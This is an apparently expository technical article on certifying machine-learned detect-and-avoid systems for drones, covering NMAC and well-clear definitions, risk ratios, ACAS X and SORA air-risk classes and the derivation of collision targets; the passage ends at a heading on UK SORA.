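# Showing that machine-learned detect-and-avoid for drones is safe enough: collision-risk targets and the evidence for them

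## What detect-and-avoid does and where machine learning enters it

Detect-and-avoid (DAA) is the set of functions that find other aircraft near a drone, judge whether they are a threat and steer the drone away from them. It replaces the lookout that a pilot on board would keep. Drones that deliver parcels or answer emergency calls often fly far out of sight of the person responsible for them, at heights where helicopters, light aeroplanes, crop dusters and gliders also fly. In many of these drones, a machine-learned component finds the other aircraft, and in some designs a learned component also chooses the manoeuvre. The developer must show an aviation authority that the system keeps collisions rare enough, and the authority must decide whether the evidence supports that claim.

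### The duty that detect-and-avoid takes over

In a crewed aircraft, the pilot has the duty to avoid other aircraft. *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, requires everyone who operates an aircraft to keep watch, weather permitting, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft", and to stay "well clear" when passing an aircraft that has the right of way. *§ 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, in the same code, also requires small drones to give way to all other aircraft.

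A drone operator normally meets this duty by keeping the drone in view and scanning the sky around it. Operators can't do either by eye when the drone is beyond visual range, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants waivers case by case, and each applicant must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other traffic. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The final version of a general rule for these flights went to regulatory review in July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. According to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*, the company Zipline has already made more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries worldwide, Google's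 offshoot Wing almost half a million and Amazon's Prime Air about 16,000.

Detect-and-avoid is the last safeguard in a series. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, sets out three layers: strategic planning, separation of traffic in flight, and collision avoidance, which acts once separation has broken down. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from crewed flight. Planning eastbound flights at odd altitudes and westbound flights at even ones keeps many pairs of aircraft apart. Controllers, or pilots looking out of the window, separate the rest. Automatic collision avoidance acts mostly in the final minute before a collision would occur.

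ICAO also asks that this last layer be independent. Planners must not count on it when they calculate whether separation is safe enough, and it must not rely on the equipment that provides separation. The same reasoning applies to drones. If a delivery company plans its routes around aircraft that broadcast their position, and the drone's avoidance system detects only those broadcasts, both layers will miss an aircraft that isn't broadcasting.

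How often the layers fail together depends heavily on the kind of flying. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. At about 75 million hours a year, that is one every eight or nine years, so the figure is based on very few events. The collision of a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 was the first in nine years. For US general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying, Katz and colleagues give about one per 4 million flight hours, a rate 160 times higher. They attribute the difference to reliance on see-and-avoid, dense traffic near airports and the scarcity of avoidance equipment in small cockpits. Low-flying drones mostly meet general aviation aircraft, although the rate is for crewed aircraft.

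### One encounter from first detection to manoeuvre

The ownship is the drone that carries the detect-and-avoid system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. An encounter occurs when an intruder comes near enough to matter.

A cooperative intruder transmits data that reveal its position, usually through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), a radio signal that gives GPS position, altitude and velocity at least once a second. One drone company told GAO that its drones detect these aircraft from a few miles away. A non-cooperative intruder transmits nothing, so the drone has to find it by camera, radar or sound. Many gliders and balloons have no electrical system to power a transmitter, some crop dusters and helicopters stay in airspace that does not require one, and certain military and police flights are allowed to switch theirs off. *Zipline* (sUAS News, 2023), the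 company's own account of its system, reports that about 30% of the small private aircraft in its drones' airspace do not transmit. Most US waivers nevertheless rely on ADS-B reception.

The harder case is a light aeroplane that transmits nothing and converges on a delivery drone with cameras. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, simulated thousands of such encounters for Amazon's MK30 drone. The drone first detects the aeroplane less than 1 km away, with less than 20 seconds left until the closest point of approach, when the two aircraft are nearest each other. The drone has to complete five steps in that time.

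1. **Detect.** The detector picks out the aeroplane in the camera images and reports an estimated position. It does not succeed on every cycle, and its chance of success depends on distance.
2. **Track.** Software links successive reports into a track and estimates the intruder's velocity. Cameras measure direction well and distance poorly, so most of the error lies along the line of sight. A Doppler radar has the opposite weakness.
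3. **Alert.** The system assumes that the intruder will hold its velocity, predicts the closest point of approach and classes the track as a threat or as clear.
4. **Choose a manoeuvre.** The drone may move in any direction at right angles to its path, but only within a tube of 30 m radius around its route, because obstacles and other drones' routes may lie outside.
5. **Fly it.** The drone moves to the edge of the tube, continues parallel to its route and starts back 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began.

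Suppose the drone flies at 30 m/s and the aeroplane comes head-on at 50 m/s. The gap closes at 80 m/s, so a detection at 800 m leaves 10 seconds. If the tracker needs two seconds to settle on a velocity and the drone needs five to reach the edge of its tube, three seconds remain for everything else, including any frames in which the detector misses the aeroplane. An airliner's system has more time, with alert thresholds that run from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, as Stroeve notes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*.

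Errors early in the chain also affect which avoidance manoeuvre works best. Camera errors spread the intruder's predicted position along the plane that contains both aircraft's velocities. Callari and colleagues found that the drone therefore does better to leave that plane by the shortest route than to make the obvious manoeuvre of steering directly away from the point where the intruder is predicted to pass. On the same simulated encounters, leaving the plane reduced the number of collisions from 81 to 34.

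### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

Actual collisions are too rare to use as a routine measure, so the field counts near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 ft (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 ft (about 30 m) vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision. Counting NMACs also lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point instead of modeling its wings and rotors.

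The risk ratio compares how often encounters end in an NMAC with the system and without it:

risk ratio = P(NMAC in an encounter, with the system) ÷ P(NMAC in the same encounter, without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0 means it prevents every NMAC. The MK30 simulation is an example, although it counts collisions instead of NMACs. It records a collision when the intruder enters a cylinder around the drone 14 m across and 7 m high (for balloons, a sphere 35 m across). A manoeuvre of at most 30 m is too short to take a drone from the centre of the NMAC volume to its edge in any direction, so counting NMACs would hide much of the benefit. In 10,000 encounters, 980 ended in a collision when the drone held its course and 34 when it used the improved rule. The risk ratio is 34 ÷ 980, or about 3.5%.

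In 9 of the 34 collisions behind that figure, the drone's manoeuvre caused a collision that would not have happened if it had held its course. Hot-air balloons were involved in 566 of the 980 original collisions, and the drone avoided all but one of these. Without the balloons, the ratio is 33 ÷ 414, or about 8%. A risk ratio therefore depends on the mix of encounters, and it does not measure how often encounters happen.

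### Where learning enters the chain

In the delivery drones now flying, machine learning is used mainly for the first step, detection. Amazon describes the MK30's perception system as machine-learning algorithms trained to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. Such a detector is a neural network, a function with very many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs match labelled examples, so nobody has to specify what an aeroplane looks like. By contrast, the avoidance rule that Callari and colleagues tested is written explicitly, in a few lines of geometry.

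Zipline's drones detect other aircraft by sound. Eight microphones along the wing record the same noise at slightly different moments, and beamforming converts those differences into the direction of the sound. Deep-learning models then separate the sound of a propeller from the rush of air. A tracker maintains many hypotheses about the source's position, velocity and type, and drops the unlikely ones as more sound arrives. A planner then keeps the drone on course, diverts it or sends it home. The training data included about 15,000 planned encounters with crewed aircraft, according to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*.

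A learned detector has the same blind spots as its sensor. Microphones are of little use for detecting balloons or gliders, and wind or road traffic can mask the sound of an engine. Researchers told GAO that cameras have trouble distinguishing aircraft from birds and that clouds may make cameras less effective. A network trained on few images of ultralights may also miss one in perfect visibility. A missed or late detection leaves too little time for the later steps, while a false detection sends the drone off its route unnecessarily, possibly towards other traffic.

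Learning can also enter at the fourth step, where, before any flight, a computer works out which manoeuvre suits each situation. Crewed aviation has already moved partly towards this approach.

### Written rules, computed tables and trained networks

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, runs on rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds in each case for the pilot to respond, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the gentlest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation. Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS cuts collision risk about 8-fold when one of the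 two aircraft carries it (a risk ratio of roughly 0.12), and about 62-fold when both carry it and both crews comply.

The rules are hard to change. Those for the current version, TCAS II, take up 744 pages of its standard, and a small adjustment can change collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. The rules also don't work well when people don't act as the designers assumed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

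ACAS X, the family of systems intended to succeed TCAS, replaces most of the hand-written decision rules with a table of numbers. Its designers first built a probabilistic model of an encounter. For vertical manoeuvres, the model describes the state of the encounter with five variables: relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until horizontal separation is lost. It gives the probability of each next state after each action, allowing for pilots who respond slowly and intruders that move unpredictably. The designers also assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

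Dynamic programming then fills in the table. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards:

cost of an action = its immediate cost + the average, weighted by probability, of the lowest cost achievable from each possible next state

As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of collision is 5% with no instruction and 1% with a climb, the expected penalties are 50 and 20, so the climb is the better choice. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%, the expected penalties are 5 and 11, so giving no instruction is better. In flight, the system averages the penalties stored in the table over the states that are possible given its sensor readings, and selects the action with the lowest average penalty.

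Stroeve groups dynamic programming with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to maximise a reward. By that classification, aviation authorities have already accepted a machine-learned product in ACAS X. The table for ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, is 80 MB, and the tables for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, are 5 GB. The published standards omit the probabilistic model and the reward function used to produce the tables.

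Approval was possible because the finished logic is part of the standard. The avionics standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, publish the TCAS logic as pseudocode and the ACAS X logic as program code, and RTCA distributes the tables. The FAA then issues a technical standard order, TSO-C119e for TCAS II and TSO-C219 for ACAS Xa, and approves installation on each aircraft type. The aviation community examines the logic once, over years of simulation and flight testing, and each manufacturer must then show that its equipment implements that logic correctly.

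A trained detector does not fit this procedure. Each developer trains its own network on its own images for its own cameras, so there is no common logic to examine once and copy. Freezing the network after training makes it as repeatable as a table, but not as easy to check. A computer can run through every entry in a five-variable table, whereas a camera image has millions of pixel values. No engineer can list all the images that contain an aeroplane or write a rule against which to check the network line by line.

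A network that only chooses manoeuvres is an easier case. It can take the same few numbers as inputs that ACAS X uses, and researchers have trained networks to reproduce the ACAS X table in compressed form. Deep reinforcement learning can do without the grid, but Katz and colleagues warn that it is often brittle and needs careful tuning to produce safe logic. They expect neural networks to require new certification processes, which would have to cover both the network and the wider system around it.

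## Defining loss of separation and near collision

A risk ratio compares two counts of events, so the developer and the regulator must agree on what counts as an event. Standards for detect-and-avoid use two events, loss of well clear and near mid-air collision (NMAC). Loss of well clear means that another aircraft has come closer than it should. An NMAC means that it has come so close that avoiding a collision was largely a matter of chance. Standards bodies define each event as entry into a volume of air around an aircraft, and the dimensions of that volume depend on the kind of aircraft involved.

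### The NMAC cylinder

The NMAC limits, 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, define a cylinder around each aircraft that is 1,000 ft across and 200 ft high. An intruder that passes 300 ft to the side and 80 ft above causes an NMAC at a straight-line distance of about 310 ft, while one that passes 110 ft directly overhead does not, because it stays outside the vertical limit.

*A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) traces these dimensions to a 1983 safety study of TCAS. Earlier researchers had used distances from 250 ft to about 1,500 ft. People who worked on early TCAS told Weinert and colleagues that its designers mainly considered the size of the aircraft that would carry it. Nobody seems to have recorded a technical reason for making the cylinder five times as wide as it is high. The FAA uses a simpler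 rule for incident reports, separation of less than 500 ft, which would include the overhead pass.

The cylinder works well in a simulator, where every position is known exactly, but it is harder to apply to real flights. The altitude reporting standard of the TCAS era required errors to stay within 125 ft in 95% of cases, a margin larger than the NMAC's vertical limit.

### Well clear as a distance and as a time

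US regulations require pilots to stay well clear of other aircraft but don't give a distance, which detect-and-avoid software must have. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), also known as F3442-23, sets the well-clear boundary for small drones at 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft above and below. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it for drones up to 25 ft across that fly slower than 100 knots and meet crewed aircraft at low altitude. A new edition replaced it in May 2025.

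Larger drones come under DO-365, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), which excludes small drones flying below 400 ft. Its definition includes time as well as distance, because a fast intruder needs attention from further away. For cooperative aircraft en route, as *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) sets out, a loss of well clear requires three conditions at once:

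- If both aircraft hold their velocity, they will pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally.
- Their altitudes differ by 450 ft or less.
- A quantity called modified tau is 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau approximates the time left before the aircraft meet. If r is the horizontal distance between them and D is 4,000 ft, then:

modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × closing speed) when r is greater than D, and 0 otherwise

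At long range, this is approximately distance divided by closing speed. Within 4,000 ft it is zero, so an aircraft that drifts slowly towards the drone still counts. Some members of RTCA's committee doubted that this definition was usable, and some objected that the committee had no formal safety analysis to guide its work.

### Choosing the boundary from unmitigated risk

A well-clear boundary should be wide enough that crossing it seldom leads to an NMAC, but no wider, because a larger volume makes the drone alert and manoeuvre more often. To measure how often a crossing leads to an NMAC, researchers simulate encounters in which neither aircraft tries to avoid the other. The unmitigated risk, P(NMAC | loss of well clear), is the share of encounters entering a candidate volume that also become NMACs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019) describes using simulations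 without avoidance to narrow the choice of boundary, then simulations with avoidance to test the remaining candidates.

If both aircraft fly straight and level and every miss distance is equally likely, the unmitigated risk is roughly the NMAC's horizontal limit times its vertical limit, divided by the same product for the well-clear boundary. For a boundary of 2,200 ft by 450 ft, that is 50,000 ÷ 990,000, or about 5%. For ASTM's 2,000 ft by 250 ft, it is 50,000 ÷ 500,000, or 10%. ASTM justifies its smaller boundary on the grounds that small drones have lower closing speeds and that an NMAC with one is less likely to be a collision. The *A2 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a university research consortium, describes a similar route to well-clear criteria for small drones, through simulation and work with a federal research panel.

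Chen, Gill and colleagues compared four candidate definitions with RTCA's original in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* (2019). RTCA had made its volume large enough to enclose most of the space in which TCAS gives instructions, so that drones would not trigger them. Non-cooperative aircraft do not interact with TCAS, so a smaller volume might be enough for them.

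The team simulated one million encounters for small, slow drones with lightweight sensors and another million for larger drones. It took the drones' flight paths from a NASA database of planned missions and generated those of the intruding aircraft with a model fitted to radar recordings. Avoidance software proposed headings, and a simulated remote pilot took 5 seconds to react, 11 to consult air traffic control if there was time, and 3 to enter the command. The table gives the results for the small drones.

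| Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Time limit | Unmitigated risk | Loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 450 ft | 15 s | 5% | 0.10 |
| 2,200 ft | 450 ft | none | 5% | 0.09 |
| 1,500 ft | 450 ft | 15 s | 7% | 0.12 |
| 2,500 ft | 450 ft | 25 s | 3.5–4% | 0.12 |
| 4,000 ft (RTCA's original) | 450 ft | 35 s | – | 0.12 |

The NMAC risk ratios were low for all five definitions, with no statistically significant difference between them, even though RTCA's volume is much larger than the others. Chen and colleagues preferred the definition with no time limit because of how it affected alerts. The small drones in these runs had perfect data on the intruder's position at any range, so the result shows that a smaller boundary need not reduce safety when sensing is good. A drone with a camera that detects intruders only at short range would have more NMACs under any of the definitions.

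### How often a near collision is a collision

The number of collisions expected from a set of NMACs is:

collisions = NMACs × P(collision | NMAC)

The traditional assumption is that a near mid-air collision (NMAC) between crewed aircraft has a probability of at most 0.1 of resulting in a collision. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) cites newer estimates of 0.025 for two crewed aircraft and between 0.0006 and 0.001 for a drone and a crewed aircraft. At these rates, a thousand NMACs would produce about 25 collisions between crewed aircraft, or at most one between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

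The difference comes from the size of the aircraft. In a simplified definition, Weinert and colleagues count a collision when the horizontal miss is less than the average of the two wingspans and the vertical miss is less than the average of the two heights. For two light aeroplanes, each 36 ft across and 9 ft high, the limits are 36 ft and 9 ft, and their product is 324 sq ft. Replacing one aeroplane with a drone 5 ft across and 1 ft high reduces the limits to 20.5 ft and 5 ft. Their product falls by about two thirds, to about 103 sq ft, while the NMAC cylinder stays the same size.

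An NMAC count is therefore a poorer stand-in for collisions when one aircraft is a small drone. Multiplying the count by a smaller probability of collision per NMAC works only if the remaining NMACs are spread through the cylinder as before, and avoidance changes that spread. Suppose two systems each leave 10 NMACs out of an original 100. The first system's 10 are direct hits that it turned into passes 90 ft overhead, while the second's are all collisions. Both systems have a risk ratio of 0.1. The problem is worse for small drones because some, like the delivery drone that Callari and colleagues simulated, cannot move far enough to leave the cylinder.

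### A smaller NMAC for two drones

When both aircraft are small drones, the ordinary NMAC is far too large. DO-396, RTCA's standard for the small-drone version of ACAS X, uses a smaller NMAC (sNMAC) for these encounters. Weinert and colleagues derived candidate sNMACs by looking for the smallest volume that satisfied the traditional assumption that at most one near collision in ten is a collision.

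Weinert and colleagues considered drones up to 25 ft across and 12 ft high. Two of the widest drones have a combined wingspan of 50 ft, which set the minimum horizontal limit, and the heights of most pairs led to a vertical minimum of 15 ft. When they varied the mix of wingspans, about 10% or fewer of the near collisions at 50 ft by 15 ft were actual collisions if small drones predominated or all sizes were equally common. If large drones predominated, the near-collision volume had to grow to 50 ft by 20 ft or 75 ft by 15 ft. They recommended a volume of at least 50 ft by 15 ft.

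They tested that volume on about 300,000 simulated encounters between drones at 16 US locations. Without avoidance, 76.8% of the encounters were ordinary NMACs, but only 9.1% entered the smaller volume. A designer who used the ordinary NMAC would be trying to prevent more than eight times as many events, most of them harmless. The smaller volume also needs a finer simulation. Two drones closing at 200 ft per second cross its width in half a second, so a simulator that checks positions once a second can miss the event.

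A well-clear boundary for two drones is less settled. *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, by Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues, described the term as not yet adopted. The paper gave the FAA a map of mid-air collision risk ratios for different boundary sizes and detection ranges. The FAA could use the map to choose a boundary that matched the risk it would accept.

### The collision proxy in the 2025 standard

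The scope of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) refers to safety targets for a "proxy for mid-air collision", where the 2023 edition referred to NMAC targets. It keeps the 25 ft size limit so that its assumptions about the likelihood of a collision hold. It also defines a measure for drone-to-drone encounters, aligned with the smaller NMAC, but does not yet set the required performance.

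ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (July 2025) listed guidance on the "new probabilistic definitions of LoWC and MACproxy" among the work still to do. LoWC is loss of well clear, and MACproxy is the stand-in for a mid-air collision. ASTM's public summaries give no dimensions or threshold for either. The wording suggests that both are defined by the probability of a collision rather than by one fixed distance for every pair of aircraft.

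If so, a developer could size the proxy for a particular drone. For the 5 ft drone and the light aeroplane above, the horizontal and vertical limits for a collision have a product of about 103 square feet. For one proxy event in ten to be a collision, the product must be ten times as large, for example 65 ft horizontally by 16 ft vertically. Such a proxy would follow actual collisions much more closely than the NMAC does, but results would be harder to compare, because two operators who both report no proxy collisions could have been counting different events. ASTM's list of tasks includes dealing with incident logs in which operators have used different proxies.

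### One pass under each definition

Suppose an aeroplane approaches a drone almost head-on at a closing speed of 250 ft per second (about 76 m/s). Both fly level, and at the closest point they are 300 ft apart horizontally and 80 ft vertically.

| Event | Horizontal and vertical limits | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of well clear, DO-365 | 4,000 ft and 450 ft, with modified tau of 35 s | Yes, 41 s before closest approach |
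| Loss of well clear, ASTM 2023 | 2,000 ft and 250 ft | Yes, 8 s before |
| NMAC | 500 ft and 100 ft | Yes, 1.6 s before |
| Proxy from the example above | 65 ft and 16 ft | No |
| Smaller NMAC, if both were drones | 50 ft and 15 ft | No |

Under DO-365, the drone loses well clear when the aeroplane is about 10,300 ft away. Callari and colleagues' drone first detects an intruder at less than 1 km (3,300 ft), so it would lose well clear before it could start to manoeuvre. Under ASTM's boundary, it would still have a few seconds to act.

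### Why standards limit both ratios

Suppose that 1,000 encounters without a detect-and-avoid system produce 400 losses of well clear, of which 40 become NMACs. System A detects every intruder but manoeuvres at the last moment, leaving 360 losses of well clear and 4 NMACs. Its loss-of-well-clear ratio (LR) of 0.90 is poor, but its NMAC risk ratio (RR) of 0.10 is excellent. System B manoeuvres early, but it detects intruders by their movement across the camera image. Aircraft on a collision course hardly move across the image, so B misses many of the most dangerous intruders. It leaves 100 losses of well clear and 30 NMACs, giving an LR of 0.25 and an RR of 0.75.

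Because every NMAC is also a loss of well clear, the two ratios are linked:

RR = LR × (P(NMAC | loss of well clear) with the system ÷ the same probability without it)

Without a system, 10% of losses of well clear become NMACs. With System A, about 1% do. System B prevents three quarters of the losses of well clear, but 30% of those that remain become NMACs.

The RR alone would favour System A, even though that system still lets the drone get close to the crewed aircraft in nine out of ten of the original cases. The crewed aircraft's pilot may then swerve, perhaps towards the drone. Underhill and colleagues argue that once a manoeuvre is needed to avoid an imminent collision, the aircraft without the right of way has already failed to yield. ASTM therefore limits the LR as well as the RR, so that some of the risk reduction must happen before well clear is lost.

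## Setting the target: from a tolerable collision rate to a required risk ratio

A risk ratio measures how much of the danger a detect-and-avoid system removes. The required ratio can be set in two ways. One is to start from a target level of safety, the highest tolerated number of collisions per flight hour, and calculate the risk ratio that would achieve it. The other is to fix the ratio in a standard, regardless of traffic. European and UK rules combine the two, while ASTM's standard for small drones fixes the ratio.

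### The target equation

Take a drone with no detect-and-avoid system. Its rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) is the number of encounters per flight hour times the probability that an encounter ends in an NMAC. Adding the system leaves the number of encounters unchanged and multiplies that probability by the risk ratio (RR). Only some of the remaining NMACs are collisions, so:

collisions per flight hour = unmitigated NMACs per flight hour × RR × P(collision | NMAC)

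Putting the target on the left and solving for the risk ratio gives:

required RR = target ÷ (unmitigated NMACs per flight hour × P(collision | NMAC))

The expression in brackets is the collision rate without the system. Suppose a drone would have 5 unmitigated NMACs per million flight hours and one NMAC in ten is a collision. Without the system, it would have 0.5 collisions per million hours. If the target is one collision in 10 million hours, or 0.1 per million, the RR must be no higher than 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which means the system has to prevent at least four out of five NMACs.

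The number of NMACs rises in proportion to the density of other traffic. The table shows the same calculation at one-tenth and ten times the assumed density.

| Unmitigated NMACs per million hours | Collisions per million hours with no system | Required RR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 (target already met) |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.02 |

A required RR above 1 means the drone would meet the target with no system. At the other extreme, the system must prevent 49 out of 50 NMACs. In the estimates that Katz and colleagues report, TCAS achieves this only when both aircraft carry it and both crews comply. A tenfold error in the traffic estimate is therefore enough to change the requirement from no system to an exceptionally good one.

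### How easily the inputs go wrong

A tenfold error in traffic density is easy to make at low altitude, where a few flights account for most of the traffic. Seen from the side, the NMAC cylinder is 1,000 ft wide and 200 ft high. If the drone and the other traffic close at 50 m/s on average, this area sweeps through about 3.3 cubic kilometres of air per hour. Five NMACs per million hours then corresponds to about 1.5 aircraft per million cubic kilometres, assuming that traffic is spread evenly. Over a district of 1,000 square kilometres, that density is equivalent to one crewed aircraft flying below 150 m for about two hours a year. A helicopter that inspects power lines there for 20 hours a year would raise the rate about tenfold. Traffic is also denser near airfields, along valleys and in daylight, so even an accurate average for the district can be wrong for a particular route.

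The probability that an NMAC is a collision matters just as much, and published values differ by a factor of more than 100. The other two assumptions in the table are the same as in the example.

| P(collision \| NMAC) | Basis | Required RR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Traditional upper limit | 0.2 |
| 0.025 | Newer estimate for two crewed aircraft | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | Simulation of air taxis | 4 |
| 0.001 | Upper estimate for a drone and a crewed aircraft | 20 |

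The air-taxi value comes from *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), which counts a collision when two aircraft pass within 10 m of each other horizontally. The paper estimates collisions per flight hour in much the same way as the target equation. It multiplies by an assumed risk ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X instead of simulating the avoidance system, so the resulting collision rate depends heavily on an input that the simulation did not test. The assumed ratio is about a third of the one that Katz and colleagues' estimate implies for two aircraft with TCAS.

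Underhill and colleagues recommend that safety cases account for the size and shape of the aircraft by estimating the likelihood of an actual collision as the risk ratio times the unmitigated P(collision | NMAC). This estimate is too high or too low if avoidance changes where in the cylinder the remaining NMACs occur.

The duty to see and avoid applies even if a developer could argue from the lowest values in the table that a small drone needs no detect-and-avoid system. *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets two separate requirements: the operation must be safe, and it must comply with this duty. In remote parts of northern Sweden, for example, traffic may be so sparse that a drone is safe enough with no further measures, but its operator must still offer another way to meet the duty or obtain a waiver.

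### The target level of safety in SORA 2.5

In Europe, drone flights beyond visual range usually come under the "specific" category, which covers flights too risky for the general rules but not risky enough to need the certification that airliners go through. One accepted way to assess such a flight is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities and other bodies. JARUS released version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), and EASA adopted a European version in September 2025 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

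The text attached to that decision, EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), sets two targets for air risk:

- fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) where aircraft mainly separate themselves by see-and-avoid, which is mostly in uncontrolled airspace;
- one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) where air traffic control provides separation, which is mostly in controlled airspace.

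JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to third parties than crewed aviation does. The values are somewhat stricter than crewed aviation's record. Katz and colleagues give a collision rate for US general aviation that is 2.5 times the first target, and one for jet transports that is 1.5 times the second.

Because both targets are rates, neither limits the total number of collisions. A fleet that flies a million hours a year and just meets the first target would have a collision about once every ten years. If it flew ten times as many hours, it would have about one a year at the same collision rate per flight hour.

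### From airspace to air risk class

An operator who uses SORA normally follows three steps instead of calculating a collision rate. The steps produce an air risk class and then a required level of performance.

The operator first finds the initial air risk class (ARC) with a decision tree. The tree divides airspace into 12 types according to height, air traffic control, proximity to an airport, and whether the ground below is urban or rural, and assigns each type to one of four classes. ARC-a covers airspace where crewed aircraft are not normally expected, such as a reserved area or the air close to obstacles. Collision risk increases from ARC-b through ARC-c to ARC-d. A delivery drone flying below 150 m in uncontrolled airspace starts in ARC-b over the countryside and in ARC-c over a town. Near an airport in controlled airspace, it starts in ARC-d.

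The classes are qualitative. According to Annex C of SORA, in EASA's 2024 compilation, experts rated each type of airspace on the factors that affect how often aircraft meet: how many there are, how their paths cross and how they move. Traffic density is rated from 1 to 5, but the ratings don't correspond to numbers of aircraft per cubic kilometre, so the operator cannot use them in the target equation.

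In the second step, the operator may argue for a lower class by planning the flight differently, for instance by flying at three in the morning or keeping to the edge of an airport's airspace where crewed aircraft rarely go. To move a flight over a town from ARC-c to ARC-b, the operator has to show that local traffic is as sparse as at low height over the countryside. The authority decides whether to accept the argument and can also raise the class. In an example from Annex C, a drone is surveying a forest in ARC-b near an airport, and the authority raises the airspace to ARC-d for the week of an air show there.

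The resulting residual class determines SORA's tactical mitigation performance requirement, which is how well the drone must deal with the aircraft it still meets.

### The performance each class demands

The current rules and an older annex each supply part of the requirement.

| Residual class | Performance level (SORA 2.5) | Highest risk ratio (Annex D, 2019) | Share of aircraft to detect (Annex D, 2019) | Proof of performance (Annex D, 2019) |
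|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | None | None | None | None |
| ARC-b | Low | 0.66 | About 50% | Operator's declaration |
| ARC-c | Medium | 0.33 | About 90% | Evidence from the operator |
| ARC-d | High | 0.1 | As RTCA or EUROCAE standards require | Evidence checked by a competent third party |

JARUS (2019) first published the risk ratios in Annex D, edition 1.0, on 30 January 2019, and EASA adopted the same values that year. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) says that version 2.5 changed the main body and Annexes A, B and E, and added Annexes F and I. It does not list Annex D among the changes, and the 2025 decision keeps the older material in force. An operator applying today therefore takes the collision target and performance level from the 2025 text and the risk ratio from the 2019 text.

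Where the risk ratio and the other criteria conflict, Annex D gives the risk ratio priority. In ARC-b the two are compatible. If a drone detects half of all aircraft and the undetected half are equally dangerous, its risk ratio cannot fall below 0.5, but it can still meet the required 0.66 while failing to avoid about a third of the aircraft it detects. The requirement covers all tactical measures together, so a service that separates traffic during flight can count towards it alongside the drone's own equipment. Annex D warns that such measures can interfere with each other when they act on the same encounter.

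SORA sets no limit on the loss-of-well-clear ratio (LR). Annex C treats keeping apart and avoiding a collision as one continuous task that ends with preventing an NMAC. A drone that always manoeuvres at the last moment could therefore meet the risk ratio for its class.

These ratios do not seem to follow from the collision targets, because working backwards from them gives implausible collision rates for drones without the system. If a system with an RR of 0.66 only just meets the target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour in ARC-b, the rate without it must be 0.15 per million hours. In ARC-c, the same target and an RR of 0.33 imply a rate of 0.30. In ARC-d, where the stricter target of 10⁻⁹ usually applies, an RR of 0.1 implies only 0.01. Taken literally, the unmitigated collision rate in ARC-d, the riskiest airspace, would be a fifteenth of the rate over quiet countryside in ARC-b.

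The ratios therefore can't have come from the targets by this equation alone. JARUS writes that they derive from "several studies" and refers readers to an Annex G for the details, but EASA's version of SORA 2.5 does not include that annex. Meeting the required risk ratio does not by itself demonstrate a collision rate of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹.

### How UK SORA differs

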